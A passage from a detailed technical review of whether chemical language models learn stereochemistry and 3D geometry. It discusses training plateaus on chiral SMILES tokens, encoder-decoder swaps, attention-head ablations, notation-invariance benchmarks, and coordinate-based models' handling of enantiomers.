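Closely matched cases would also help. Steier used isomers, molecules with the same atoms but different structures, and tested whether a classifier could tell which of two had the higher value of a property. The classifier scored at chance from composition alone, as expected, and 94.6% from activations with composition removed. But most isomers differ in their bonds, and Steier notes that these activations reflect bond connectivity as well as geometry. Tests of string models need to compare pairs of atoms that have the same elements, ring membership and number of bonds between them, but different average distances. For example, the fluorines in 1,2-difluoroethene are three bonds apart in both forms of the molecule, but they are roughly 2.8 Å apart when on the same side of the double bond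 and 3.6 Å apart when on opposite sides.

Testing for handedness requires a separate experimental design. The researcher would write each molecule in many valid atom orders, so that `@` and `@@` are equally common for R and S stereocentres. The R or S label then depends on the token and the order of the neighbours together, and neither predicts it alone. A linear probe cannot combine the two itself, so if it succeeds on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, the network learned to combine them during training.

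It could still have done so symbolically, by working out a parity. A test for something more spatial would measure handedness and torsion together. A molecule's mirror image has torsion angles of the opposite sign, so changing `@` to `@@` should also change the sign of the sines that the probe decodes throughout the molecule.

The last step is to test whether the model uses any geometry that the probe finds. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test outside chemistry in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They decoded the positions of objects from general-purpose models, then altered the representations to see whether the models relied on them. A chemical version would shift a molecule's activations from extended towards folded and measure the effect on a prediction that depends on shape. The model is using geometry if that prediction changes in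 the right direction while the model's description of atoms and bonds stays the same, and a random shift of equal size has no such effect.

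## Training and ablation experiments on handedness

Researchers have already run interventions of this kind for handedness. They have followed models as they learn the chiral tokens `@` and `@@`, swapped parts between earlier and later copies of a model, and disabled attention heads to see which outputs go wrong. Most of this work comes from one laboratory at the University of Tokyo and uses one task, in which the model reads a SMILES string with its atoms in random order and writes the canonical string for the same molecule.

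Copying the chiral tokens across doesn't work, because the two strings often list a stereocentre's neighbours in different orders, as the spellings of L-alanine do. To write the right token reliably, a model has to do the equivalent of three steps:

1. Find the stereocentre's four neighbours in the input, where branches and ring digits may have put them far apart.
2. Find the order in which the canonical string will list them, which depends on the whole molecule.
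3. Keep or change the token according to the parity of the swaps between the two orders.

### The stall in SMILES translation

In *Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures*, Yoshikai, Mizuno and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on this task with about 30 million molecules from the ZINC-15 database. Its encoder reads the input string, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. They measured perfect accuracy, the share of molecules for which the whole output string is correct, and partial accuracy, the share of individual characters that are correct.

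Partial accuracy rose quickly to nearly 1, while perfect accuracy rose slowly. The model reproduced small substructures almost perfectly when perfect accuracy was only about 0.3. Partial accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model learns handedness, because a 40-character string with one wrong chiral token scores 0.975 even though it describes a different molecule.

Yoshikai and colleagues then repeated the training with 14 sets of starting weights and two orders of the data, for 28 runs in all. Many runs improved without stalling. In others, perfect accuracy stayed near 0.6 from about step 10,000 to step 70,000 and then jumped to nearly 1, or it stayed low until training ended at step 80,000. Whether a run stalled depended on its starting weights, not on the order of the data.

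To find the cause of the stall, they recalculated perfect accuracy while ignoring one type of character at a time, and found that the chiral tokens accounted for it. Most of the wrong strings at that stage were correct except for having `@` in place of `@@` or the reverse. The model made both errors, so it was not simply defaulting to the more common token, and some runs stalled even on data with equal numbers of the two. Runs that never stalled also learned the chiral tokens later than most other characters.

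They tried four remedies:

- They removed half of the molecules without chiral tokens, so that the model saw handedness more often. This did not help.
- They replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, a variant that handles regularisation differently. This did not help either.
- They drew the starting weights from a different distribution, known as He initialisation. Learning became much slower, and they stopped after five runs.
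- They moved layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, so that it no longer interfered with the direct path between layers. Training became faster and more stable.

The last change sped up learning of all tokens, but the chiral tokens still lagged behind. It therefore did not remove whatever makes handedness hard to learn.

The stall also appeared when the input was in InChI, another text notation for molecules. Yoshikai and colleagues concluded that the difficulty is innate to the transformer and not specific to SMILES grammar. But the model still had to write SMILES, and InChI also records handedness relative to an ordering of the atoms, so changing the input notation did not remove the need to compare two orderings.

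### Pan-CORE and the sudden rise

In 2026 the same laboratory examined the stall more closely in *From Syntax to Semantics*, by Li and colleagues. The paper describes Pan-CORE, a family of three translation models trained on roughly 100 million molecules from ZINC20 and 118 million from PubChem. The encoder compresses the input into a single list of 512 numbers, and the decoder writes the canonical string from that list, so any information about the molecule's handedness has to pass through it.

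The variants have 51.5, 56.0 and 83.3 million parameters. The smallest uses the components of the original transformer. The middle one has newer components, including one that encodes the relative positions of tokens, and the largest also feeds the encoder's list into every layer of the decoder. After 700,000 training steps, all three translated at least 99.9% of short ZINC20 strings exactly. On PubChem strings of 301 to 400 tokens, the middle variant did best, with 80%.

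All three variants improved suddenly, and Li and colleagues studied this mainly in the middle one. Its accuracy on most tokens rose early in training, but its accuracy on the chiral tokens stayed around 0.4 to 0.5 for more than 30,000 steps before rising sharply. Choosing between two tokens at random would give 0.5.

Just before the jump, the model exactly translated 691 (45%) of the 1,519 ZINC20 test strings with chiral tokens. If we ignore errors in the chiral tokens, it got 1,500 right. It had learned to write the bond graph in canonical form but still chose handedness at close to chance.

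The model also became more confident during the jump. Its perplexity at chiral tokens, which is the effective number of options it spreads its probability across, fell from about 1.7 to 1.1. With two options, those values correspond to probability splits of about 77:23 and 98:2.

The jump came between steps 117,000 and 131,000 in the smallest variant, between 39,000 and 48,000 in the middle one, and between 29,500 and 35,500 in the largest. Li and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity alone is unlikely to explain the plateau. The comparison supports this only over a narrow range of sizes, since the largest variant has 1.6 times as many parameters as the smallest. The two smaller variants are nearly the same size, but the one with newer components reached the jump in about a third as many steps, so the network's design affects when the jump happens.

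Accuracy on the slashes that mark double-bond geometry improved smoothly from the start. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from chiral tokens to the rules for each symbol. A slash describes a relation between atoms close to one double bond, while a chiral token depends on up to four groups that may extend through the whole molecule. This explanation is plausible, but the data may also matter. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy on the backslash also rose slowly, but the slashes were about a hundred times rarer than the chiral tokens.

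Li and colleagues mistakenly say in this explanation that the arrangement marked by a chiral token is "based on CIP priority rules" (the Cahn-Ingold-Prelog rules). Those rules determine R/S labels, while `@` and `@@` depend only on the written order of the neighbours, as Daylight's *smiles isomers* confirms. The preprint similarly describes the model's hesitation between the two tokens as hesitation between R and S. The model does have to learn a ranking of atoms, but it is the one the software uses to write canonical strings.

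The two systems label the same molecules in different proportions. In a database of natural products, Orsi and Reymond (2026), in *Assigning the stereochemistry of natural products by machine learning*, found a 68:32 ratio of `@` to `@@` in the canonical strings, but a 49:51 ratio of R to S stereocentres.

### Swapping encoders and decoders

Several measurements suggested that the change took place mainly in the encoder. During the jump, some heads in its last two layers began to attend much more strongly to the chiral tokens, while attention in the decoder hardly changed. The encoder's activations at the chiral tokens also shrank and then grew again, while those at other tokens grew steadily. Because these are correlations, Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly by combining the encoder from before the jump with the decoder from after it, and vice versa, without further training.

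The table gives the share of strings with chiral tokens that each combination translated exactly. All the strings are at most 100 tokens long.

| Variant and test set | Both early | Only decoder late | Only encoder late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, ZINC20 | 0.477 | 0.528 | 0.803 | 0.935 |
| Middle, ZINC20 | 0.455 | 0.485 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| Largest, ZINC20 | 0.477 | 0.512 | 0.710 | 0.907 |
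| Smallest, PubChem | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.796 |
| Middle, PubChem | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.503 | 0.755 |
| Largest, PubChem | 0.448 | 0.476 | 0.560 | 0.758 |

On ZINC20, a late encoder helps much more than a late decoder in every variant. An early decoder cannot produce the right tokens with its own encoder but does much better with the late one. The encoder must therefore have started to put handedness information into the list in a form that the early decoder could partly use.

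In the middle variant, the late encoder alone provides 46% of the full gain, the late decoder alone provides 7%, and the rest appears only when both are late. Of the 506 strings that the late encoder and early decoder got wrong, 459 were correct apart from the chiral tokens, so most of the remaining errors still involve handedness. The decoder also had to learn something during the jump, or at least adjust to how the encoder now represented handedness.

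The PubChem results are weaker, especially for the middle variant, where the late encoder raises accuracy only from 0.432 to 0.503 and the late decoder lowers it slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder's representation had not settled by that stage because PubChem's molecules are longer and more varied. The errors fit this explanation, since the number of strings with mistakes outside the chiral tokens rose from 56 to 85 out of 368 when the late encoder was paired with the early decoder. A mismatch between the two halves may therefore have hidden some of the late encoder's benefit. On PubChem strings of 101 to 200 tokens, the late encoder made the middle variant worse, but the model could translate few of those strings at this point.

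### Removing attention heads

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model still relied on the heads that had changed most during the jump after all 700,000 training steps were complete. They blocked the outputs of three such heads in the middle variant's encoder and compared the result with blocking three other random heads from the same layers.

The preprint gives two sets of figures for this experiment. Its main text reports that accuracy on strings with chiral tokens fell from 0.9997 to 0.8155 on ZINC20 and from 0.9975 to 0.7826 on PubChem. Its detailed results, given below, show that 0.8155 is the accuracy on all ZINC20 strings, with or without chiral tokens.

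| Heads removed | ZINC20, strings with chiral tokens | PubChem, strings with chiral tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9993 | 0.9837 |
| Three random heads | 0.9987 | 0.9701 |
| Three chiral-sensitive heads | 0.7571 | 0.7826 |

The damage was almost entirely to handedness. Of the ZINC20 strings that the model got wrong without the three heads, 98.6% were correct apart from the chiral tokens. Before the jump, removing the same heads only lowered accuracy on these strings from 0.455 to 0.447. The heads therefore became important during the jump and were still important at the end of training.

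Other parts of the model besides these three heads also handle handedness. Removing any one of the three left accuracy on ZINC20 at 0.987 or higher, so the others could largely make up for its loss. Even without all three, the model did far better than before the jump. In the largest variant, removing the three corresponding heads left accuracy on ZINC20 at about 0.98. That model either spread the computation over more heads or used some that the researchers had not identified.

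The contrast between removing chiral-sensitive heads and removing random heads also weakens on longer strings. On PubChem strings of 101 to 200 tokens, removing three random heads cut the middle variant's overall accuracy from 0.96 to 0.74, while removing the chiral-sensitive ones cut it to 0.51. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion about specialised heads to short strings that the model translates with high confidence.

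### Neighbour order or spatial geometry

The swaps and head removals are causal evidence that the model uses information about configuration, but they don't establish that it represents this information spatially. A network that handled neighbour order symbolically, as RDKit does, would depend on its encoder and a few heads in the same way. Specialised heads aren't evidence of geometry either, since Varadi and colleagues found heads that their model needs to close rings and branches, which is a matter of grammar.

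Li and colleagues accept this limit. They describe their results as evidence for "SMILES-level chiral-token resolution", not as proof that the model applies human rules of stereochemistry. Their more ambitious phrase, "semantic emergence", is fair if it means only that the model tracks which stereoisomer a string describes, and not that it represents a tetrahedron in three dimensions.

We can infer little about geometry from the suddenness of the jump, because transformers also improve suddenly on purely arithmetical tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as adding each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17. The models quickly learned the first output, which is a copy of the first number, then made little visible progress before improving abruptly. During this plateau, their attention was already shifting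 gradually towards the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu found that strengthening attention to those inputs made the models learn faster, while weakening it prolonged the plateau.

The arithmetic of swaps gives a further reason to expect a plateau near chance. A model can find the parity by comparing pairs of neighbours and counting how many pairs change order between the input and the output. Four neighbours make six pairs. In the common case where one neighbour is a hydrogen written inside the brackets, its place is usually fixed and only three pairs matter. If the model gets each comparison right independently with probability q, and n pairs matter, the probability of choosing the right token is

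P = ½ × (1 + (2q − 1)ⁿ).

With q = 0.9, P is about 0.76 for three pairs and 0.63 for six. If even one comparison is a random guess, P is exactly 0.5, however accurate the others are. A model that only partly knows the neighbour order therefore gets little or no reward, and its accuracy can stay near chance while it improves internally. The formula is only a rough guide because real comparisons are not independent.

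Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a network must report whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that flipping any single bit changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer can fit such functions only with finely balanced weights, where small changes sharply increase the error. These results concern long inputs, whereas a stereocentre has only four neighbours, so they offer an analogy for the stall rather than an explanation.

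A different notation could test whether comparing orders is the obstacle. *Evaluation of chirality descriptors derived from SMILES heteroencoders* (Baimacheva, Gao and Aires-de-Sousa, 2025) mentions fragSMILES, which writes R or S labels directly in the string. These labels stay the same when a molecule is rewritten in another order, so a model translating between two fragSMILES strings would have to attach each label to the right stereocentre but would not need to count swaps. Parity would be the likely cause of the plateau if it disappeared with this notation, but if it remained, the cause would be something else, perhaps difficulty keeping track of which stereocentre is which.

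Learning the chiral tokens also may not make a model better at predicting properties. Yoshikai and colleagues used the encoder's activations at different stages of training to predict several molecular properties. For most properties, activations from early in training, or even before it, worked about as well as those from the end. For solubility in water, the typical error was 0.55 before training and 0.59 after 80,000 steps. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of SMILES Notational Inconsistencies on Chemical Language Models*, likewise found that inconsistent notation lowered translation accuracy but hardly affected property prediction. Knowledge of handedness could not have helped in some of these tests, because two enantiomers dissolve equally well in water. A fairer test would use properties that differ between enantiomers, such as binding to a protein.

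### Assigning stereochemistry to natural products

In the translation experiments, the input string specifies the handedness and the model has to preserve it. Orsi and Reymond, at the University of Bern, instead removed the stereochemical marks from the strings of natural products (compounds made by living organisms) and trained transformers to restore them. Their training and test data came from about 64,000 structures with fully assigned stereochemistry in the COCONUT database. They kept all stereoisomers of a structure in the same part of the data, so no model was trained on one stereoisomer and tested on another.

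They also trained their best model, NPstereo, on strings with only some of the marks removed. It assigned 80.2% of stereocentres (including double bonds) correctly when the input had no marks, and 85.9% when it had some. It got the whole molecule right in 58.4% and 63.6% of cases respectively. Control models trained on randomly assigned marks got about half of the stereocentres right.

The whole-molecule figure includes structures with no stereocentres, which make up about 19% of the data and which the models handled perfectly. Of the remaining molecules, NPstereo assigned roughly 49% completely correctly, compared with about 7% for the controls. This is still much better than chance, especially as many natural products have ten or more stereocentres.

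The model cannot have worked out absolute handedness from shape, because mirror images have the same energy and interatomic distances. Even a perfect simulation of the unmarked structure would give no reason to prefer one mirror image over the other. The information has to come from regularities in nature. For example, the amino acids in proteins share the same handedness, and related organisms often use the same enzymes to make similar compounds with the same handedness.

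NPstereo's accuracy follows these regularities. It got 88% of stereocentres right in glycosides (sugars attached to other molecules), one of its best classes, compared with 71% in benzenoids. Accuracy increased with the number of stereocentres in a molecule, probably because large natural products often contain repeated or familiar units. The model correctly assigned the anticancer compounds docetaxel and epothilone B, which have many close relatives in the database. It got one stereocentre wrong in monomethyl auristatin E, giving it the configuration most common among similar compounds. It also got three wrong in nectamazin A, whose close relatives vary in their stereochemistry.

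NPstereo also depends heavily on how a molecule is written. Its accuracy per stereocentre fell to 44.6% on strings in a non-canonical order, not far above the controls' 36% to 38%. This drop is due to its training and is not a general limit. Another model, trained on about 50 random spellings of each molecule, scored 80.0% on canonical strings and 79.5% on non-canonical ones. That model had to adjust the chiral tokens to the order of the neighbours, as the Tokyo models do. It had learned which handedness is typical of a structure and how to write it in many ways, neither of which requires coordinates.

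Geometry could still help with relative configuration, the arrangement of a molecule's stereocentres with respect to each other. In a small bridged ring system, for example, the configuration of one bridgehead can fix that of the other, because the alternative would strain the bonds too much. NPstereo may have learned some of these constraints, or it may have memorised the configurations of ring systems that recur across natural products. Researchers could test this with strained ring systems unlike any in its training data, counting an answer as correct if it matches either the molecule or its mirror image.

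## Tests on mirror-image and rewritten molecules

A model that tracks molecules, and not only strings, should respond when a stereocentre is inverted but not when the same molecule is written as a different string. Both tests are needed because a model can easily pass either one for the wrong reason. A model that reacts to every changed character will respond to every inversion, and rewrites that flip a chiral token won't affect a model that ignores those tokens.

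L-alanine shows how the two tests pull apart. Turning `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` into its mirror image takes one edit, the removal of an `@`. Turning it into `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, another spelling of L-alanine, takes three. If e is the embedding of a string and d the distance between two embeddings, a model that tracks the molecule should satisfy

d(e(string), e(rewritten string)) < d(e(string), e(mirror image)).

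If a model represents three-dimensional structure, its representations of two strings for the same molecule should be closer together than its representations of two mirror-image molecules, but a model that relies on overlapping characters reverses this order. Existing studies mostly measure the two distances separately, so they test this comparison only indirectly.

### Ten edits and two rewrites

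Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, ran both kinds of test on CLIMB, a family of chemical language models with 41.4 million parameters each. The versions share one architecture but differ in their pretraining. Some learned to fill in hidden tokens, others learned to predict 217 descriptors (numbers that RDKit calculates from a structure), and one control had no training at all. The test had four steps:

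1. They took molecules from drug-discovery datasets and made 1,000 pairs for each of ten structural edits, such as inverting a stereocentre. They wrote both partners as canonical SMILES, so the strings differ only where the edit requires it.
2. They made two control sets in which only the notation changed. One lists the atoms in a different order. The other writes aromatic rings with alternating single and double bonds, so that benzene becomes `C1=CC=CC=C1`.
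3. They trained a classifier based on decision trees to tell edited molecules from originals by their embeddings, and tested it on pairs that shared no molecule with the training set.
4. They repeated this with counts of characters and character pairs, and with fingerprints, which record the small substructures that a molecule contains.

The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random edited molecule above a random original. It should be near 1 for a structural edit and 0.5, the chance level, for a change of notation. Three of the edits show the main differences:

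| Edit | Fingerprints | Untrained CLIMB | Pretrained CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereocentre inverted | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Group moved between the meta and para positions of a ring | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Ordinary carbon replaced by carbon-13 | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Pretraining thus removed a sensitivity to handedness that the untrained network had. But that sensitivity was shallow, because an embedding computed with random weights depends mostly on how many times each token appears in the string. Exchanging `@` for `@@` changes those counts, while moving a group around a ring only reorders the tokens.

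The classifier also receives each embedding without its partner, so it can succeed only if an edit tends to shift embeddings in a consistent direction. Suppose every original had one stereocentre, with the 68:32 ratio of `@` to `@@` that Orsi and Reymond found in natural products. A classifier that used only the chiral token would score 0.68, but it would score 0.5 if the two tokens were equally common. The classifier could also score poorly on embeddings from a model that identified R and S correctly, because inversion would shift some embeddings towards R and others towards S. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model gives mirror images the same embedding.

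Sieben and Zimmermann attribute the failure to "stereo-invariant pretraining", during which the models learn to ignore the chiral tokens. This can happen because the pretraining strings lack stereochemical marks, as they did for Kim, Na and Lee's model, or because the task doesn't depend on the marks. Most standard descriptors have the same value for both enantiomers, so a model trained to predict them gains little by distinguishing the two. The CLIMB version trained on descriptors also missed changes in double-bond configuration. Many calculated descriptors are unaffected by such changes, but Sieben and Zimmermann's explanation that the changes don't affect physicochemical properties is too broad. The two forms of 1,2-dichloroethene, for example, boil more than 10 °C apart.

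Many chemical language models were trained on strings with few or no stereochemical marks, so their failures on mirror images may come from the data rather than a limit of the network. Pan-CORE, which had to reproduce the marks, learned to write them correctly.

CLIMB also did badly on rewritten strings. Its embeddings differed greatly between strings for the same molecule, whereas a fingerprint depends only on the molecule and so stays the same. Pretraining on randomly rewritten strings barely helped.

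Other results from the same study suggest that filling in hidden tokens teaches models less chemistry than one might expect. On a test built around activity cliffs, where a small structural change has a large effect on potency, pretraining on English Wikipedia articles gave 93% of the improvement over the untrained network that pretraining on SMILES gave. But on BACE, a set of enzyme inhibitors, Wikipedia gave only 30%.

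### Finding the same molecule under another spelling

Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, used rewritten strings in a search task called AMORE. They embedded the string for every molecule in a set, rewrote all the strings in the same way, and embedded the rewritten versions. For each original, they checked whether the nearest rewritten string described the same molecule. The main set contained about 3,300 molecules, so random guessing would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

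The table shows results for three of the twelve models. Text+Chem T5 was trained on chemical strings and ordinary text, ChemBERTa on SMILES, and SciFive on general and biomedical text with no SMILES. The second column gives the average number of token edits between the two spellings, divided by the length of the original.

| Rewriting | Relative edit distance | Text+Chem T5 | ChemBERTa | SciFive |
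|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring digits renumbered | 0.04 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.5% |
| Aromatic rings written with alternating bonds | 0.46 | 76.8% | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| RDKit's canonical form | 0.53 | 63.0% | 26.6% | 29.7% |
| Random atom order | 0.65 | 46.9% | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| All hydrogens written out | 2.23 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

All twelve models did worse the more a rewrite changed the text. SciFive beat ChemBERTa on every kind of rewrite, so chemical training is not necessary for a good score. Much of the models' success seems to come from characters shared by the original and rewritten strings, especially with renumbered rings, where the text hardly changes. Shared characters don't explain all of it, because Text+Chem T5 did much better than SciFive on the harder rewrites. Training data rarely includes strings with written-out hydrogens, which may explain why the models failed almost completely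 on them.

Ganeeva and colleagues ran a harder version of the test with 918 isomers of C₉H₁₂N₂O, so a model could not find the match by counting atoms. When the atoms were listed in random order, Text+Chem T5's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 15.8%, and SciFive's from 22.6% to 6.7%.

AMORE doesn't test whether a model distinguishes mirror-image molecules, because a model that discarded every chiral token could still score 100% on a set without stereoisomers. Adding each molecule's mirror image, written in the original atom order, to the search would make AMORE a test of the inequality above.

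Rewriting a molecule also affects what models predict. In one test of predicting solubility in water, writing out the hydrogens raised the typical error from 0.87 to 7.93. In *Chemical Language Models Have Problems with Chemistry*, an earlier study by the same team, the same change made models describe molecules much less accurately. MolT5-large's score for overlap with reference descriptions fell from 0.51 to 0.17.

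General-purpose language models have also performed worse on rewritten strings. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini on questions about the shortest path between two atoms fell by about 40% when the atoms were listed in random order. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports lower accuracy on rewritten strings when models count or locate features of a molecule.

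Training on many spellings can help, but how much depends on the measure. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that training on randomised SMILES made predictions more consistent across up to 100 spellings of each simple molecule tested. This is compatible with the weak effect on CLIMB's embeddings, because the part of a network that makes the final prediction can ignore spelling differences that remain in the embedding.

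### Why ChemBERTa-2 misses mirror images

Xu and Qin (2026), in *EnzDecomp*, directly measured the distance between ChemBERTa-2's embeddings of mirror-image molecules (enantiomers). They used data from laboratory screens that test many related enzymes on the same compounds, which included 43 pairs of enantiomers. The distance was zero for every pair.

The information about handedness was probably lost in the tokeniser, the software that cuts a string into tokens. It is unlikely to have been lost when Xu and Qin prepared the strings, because they kept the stereochemical marks when they standardised the compounds. The network is also an unlikely cause. Training can push two embeddings close together, but a network that receives different tokens will almost never return identical numbers, let alone for all 43 pairs.

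The tokeniser is therefore the most likely cause. *Transformers for molecular property prediction* (2024) lists it as based on common characters, with a vocabulary of up to 591 tokens, but doesn't specify whether it distinguishes `[C@H]` from `[C@@H]`. If it converts both to the same tokens, the network receives identical input for the two enantiomers and can't learn to tell them apart. Xu and Qin don't state the cause, so this is an inference. Comparing the token lists for two enantiomers would confirm or refute it.

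ChemBERTa-2's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a transformer can learn handedness. *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the tokenisers of many current models also obscure information about individual atoms.

Later processing can also lose stereochemistry. Xu and Qin compressed a set of molecular descriptors to 128 numbers per molecule, as is often done to simplify a predictor's input. The compressed descriptors kept 71.8% of the squared distance between isomers with different bonds, but only 30.4% of the squared distance between enantiomers.

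### Models that receive coordinates

A model given coordinates may still fail to distinguish stereoisomers. Han, Zhang and Zhao (*SenCos-GEM*, 2026) compared the model GEM, which uses bond lengths and angles, with their own modified version. They selected 500 families of stereoisomers for each of four sizes, generated a conformer for every isomer and scaled all the embeddings to length 1.

| Stereocentres | Isomers in the family | Average distance in GEM | Average distance in SenCos-GEM |
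|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.119 |

For embeddings of length 1, the largest possible distance is 2. A distance of 0.007 corresponds to an angle of about 0.4° between two embeddings, so GEM's embeddings of the isomers are nearly identical. SenCos-GEM raises the angle to about 5° for families with one stereocentre.

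It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from distinguishing handedness. The two isomers in those families are enantiomers, and exact mirror images have the same bond lengths and angles. But Han and colleagues generated each conformer separately, so the two may also have differed in ways unrelated to handedness. In another experiment, they randomly shifted each molecule's atoms by up to 0.25 Å along each axis, and SenCos-GEM separated the shifted structures from the originals much better than GEM did. SenCos-GEM may therefore be more sensitive to small differences in shape of any kind. Comparing two conformers of the same isomer would have provided a baseline for differences unrelated to handedness.

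In *3DCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that controls for this problem. They took 4,057 chiral drug-like molecules, generated their stereoisomers and twisted the conformers slightly so that the shapes of different isomers overlapped. They then discarded any conformer whose R or S labels had changed, which left 52,391. The benchmark also tests whether distances between embeddings follow differences in shape and energy between conformers of one molecule. It leaves out models that read only strings, since all conformers of a molecule share the same string.

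In the table, the shape and energy columns give rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The enantiomer column gives a separation score, where 0.5 is chance level. E3FP is a hand-designed three-dimensional fingerprint, and the other methods are neural networks.

| Method | Shape | Enantiomers | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3FP | 0.406 | 0.486 | 0.026 |
| GemNet | 0.560 | 0.577 | 0.078 |
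| MolAE | 0.640 | 0.782 | 0.039 |
| MolSpectra | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.023 |
| Uni-Mol | 0.697 | 0.622 | 0.043 |
| FMG | – | 0.706 | 0.015 |
| MACE | – | 0.485 | 0.236 |

Success on one measure is a poor predictor of success on the others. Uni-Mol tracks shape best but separates enantiomers only moderately well. MACE, which was trained on energies and forces, tracks energy best but separates enantiomers no better than chance.

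The training task may explain why MolAE does better than Uni-Mol on enantiomers. Uni-Mol learns to restore coordinates that random noise has shifted. This noise can invert a stereocentre, so the model may learn to map one configuration to the other. MolAE instead has to rebuild missing atoms from the rest of the structure. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it separately.

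Further training can help a model distinguish stereoisomers. FMG, which represents a molecule as densities on a three-dimensional grid, scored close to 0.999 after training that moved its representations of conformers of the same stereoisomer closer together and those of different stereoisomers further apart.

### Noticing a difference and predicting its effect

A model can give two mirror-image molecules (enantiomers) different embeddings without predicting how their behaviour differs. Smell provides a test, because some enantiomers have different odours. In *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Uni-Mol2, a successor to Uni-Mol, to predict the probability of each of 138 odour labels, such as "fruity". They compared it with OpenPOM, which uses the bond graph, on 11 pairs of enantiomers.

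OpenPOM gave identical predictions for both molecules in each of the 11 pairs. Uni-Mol2's predictions differed for every pair, but only slightly. Summed over the 138 labels, the probabilities differed by 0.36 on average, or about 0.003 per label. Both molecules in one pair received the profile "coconut, coumarinic, creamy, sweet", although their recorded odours differ.

In the reference data, 34 labels applied to only one member of a pair. Uni-Mol2 gave the higher probability to the correct enantiomer for 19 of them, or 55.9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44.8% to 69.0%, so the result is compatible with chance. The model distinguishes between the molecules, but there's no good evidence that it can predict which one has the odour.

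The sensitivity may not come from the coordinates, because Uni-Mol2 also receives explicit stereochemical features. The conformers of the two enantiomers were again generated separately and were not exact reflections. Han and colleagues suggest a comparison with a bond-graph model that includes handedness, which would help isolate the coordinates' contribution.

Odour labels are also noisy. Recent experiments with human subjects have found that it isn't generally true that one enantiomer of limonene smells of lemon and the other of orange, although many textbooks say so. Enzyme screens give clearer results. Xu and Qin examined 37 enzymes that each act on only one enantiomer of galactitol 6-phosphate. Of these, 26 act on the D form and 11 on the L form, so a model must predict which form each enzyme acts on.

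| Model | D-selective enzymes correct | L-selective enzymes correct | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP and EnzRank | 0 of 26 | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| EZSpecificity | 19 of 26 | 1 of 11 | 41.1% |
| EnzDecomp | 15 of 26 | 9 of 11 | 69.8% |

ESP and EnzRank got 0% because they gave the two enantiomers equal scores for every enzyme, and the test gives no credit for ties. EZSpecificity, which uses a three-dimensional model of the substrate docked in the enzyme, distinguished the enantiomers but mostly favoured the D form, regardless of which one the enzyme acts on.

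EnzDecomp, Xu and Qin's own model, did best without docking. It describes the substrate's handedness with local parity features from RDKit and combines them with a three-dimensional description of the enzyme's binding pocket. A symbolic record of configuration can thus be more useful than coordinates if the model learns to relate it to the enzyme. This advantage disappeared when both molecules in an enantiomer pair were new to the model. In 17 such cases, EnzDecomp averaged 55.1% and EZSpecificity 57.0%, both close to the 50% a model would get by always choosing the same form.

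## Comparison with models that are given coordinates

Networks that take atomic positions as input don't need to infer a molecule's shape from text, so they are a natural standard for judging string models. If a string model arranges molecules internally much as these networks do, it may have recovered some of the same geometry. But this inference depends on what the coordinate models represent, and many of them cannot represent handedness.

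### Rotation and reflection

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A function f of the atomic positions x is invariant if f(Rx) = f(x) for any rotation R, and equivariant if f(Rx) = R f(x).

For example, if the hydrogen atom of hydrogen fluoride is at (0, 0, 0) and the fluorine is at (1, 0, 0), measured in bond lengths, the vector from hydrogen to fluorine is (1, 0, 0). A quarter turn of the molecule about the z-axis moves the fluorine to (0, 1, 0), so the vector becomes (0, 1, 0). The vector is equivariant because it turns with the molecule, and its length is invariant because it stays 1.

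SchNet, an early network for predicting molecular energies, uses only distances, so its internal features are invariant. Other networks, such as PaiNN and MACE, also pass vectors from layer to layer. In a pre-trained MACE, Steier found that the two kinds of feature hold different information. The invariant features explained 76% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals, while the lengths of the vectors explained 34%. For the dipole moment, a vector that describes how charge is separated across the molecule, the vectors explained 59% and the invariant features 38%.

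Distances are also invariant under reflection, since |Rxᵢ − Rxⱼ| = |R(xᵢ − xⱼ)| = |xᵢ − xⱼ| whether R is a rotation or a reflection. Bond angles follow from distances by the cosine rule, so they are invariant too. A network that uses only distances and angles therefore cannot distinguish exact mirror images, however it is trained.

A network that handles vectors can also fail to distinguish mirror-image molecules if its design makes the final features invariant under reflection. This probably explains why MACE separated enantiomers no better than chance in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

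### A signed product that detects handedness

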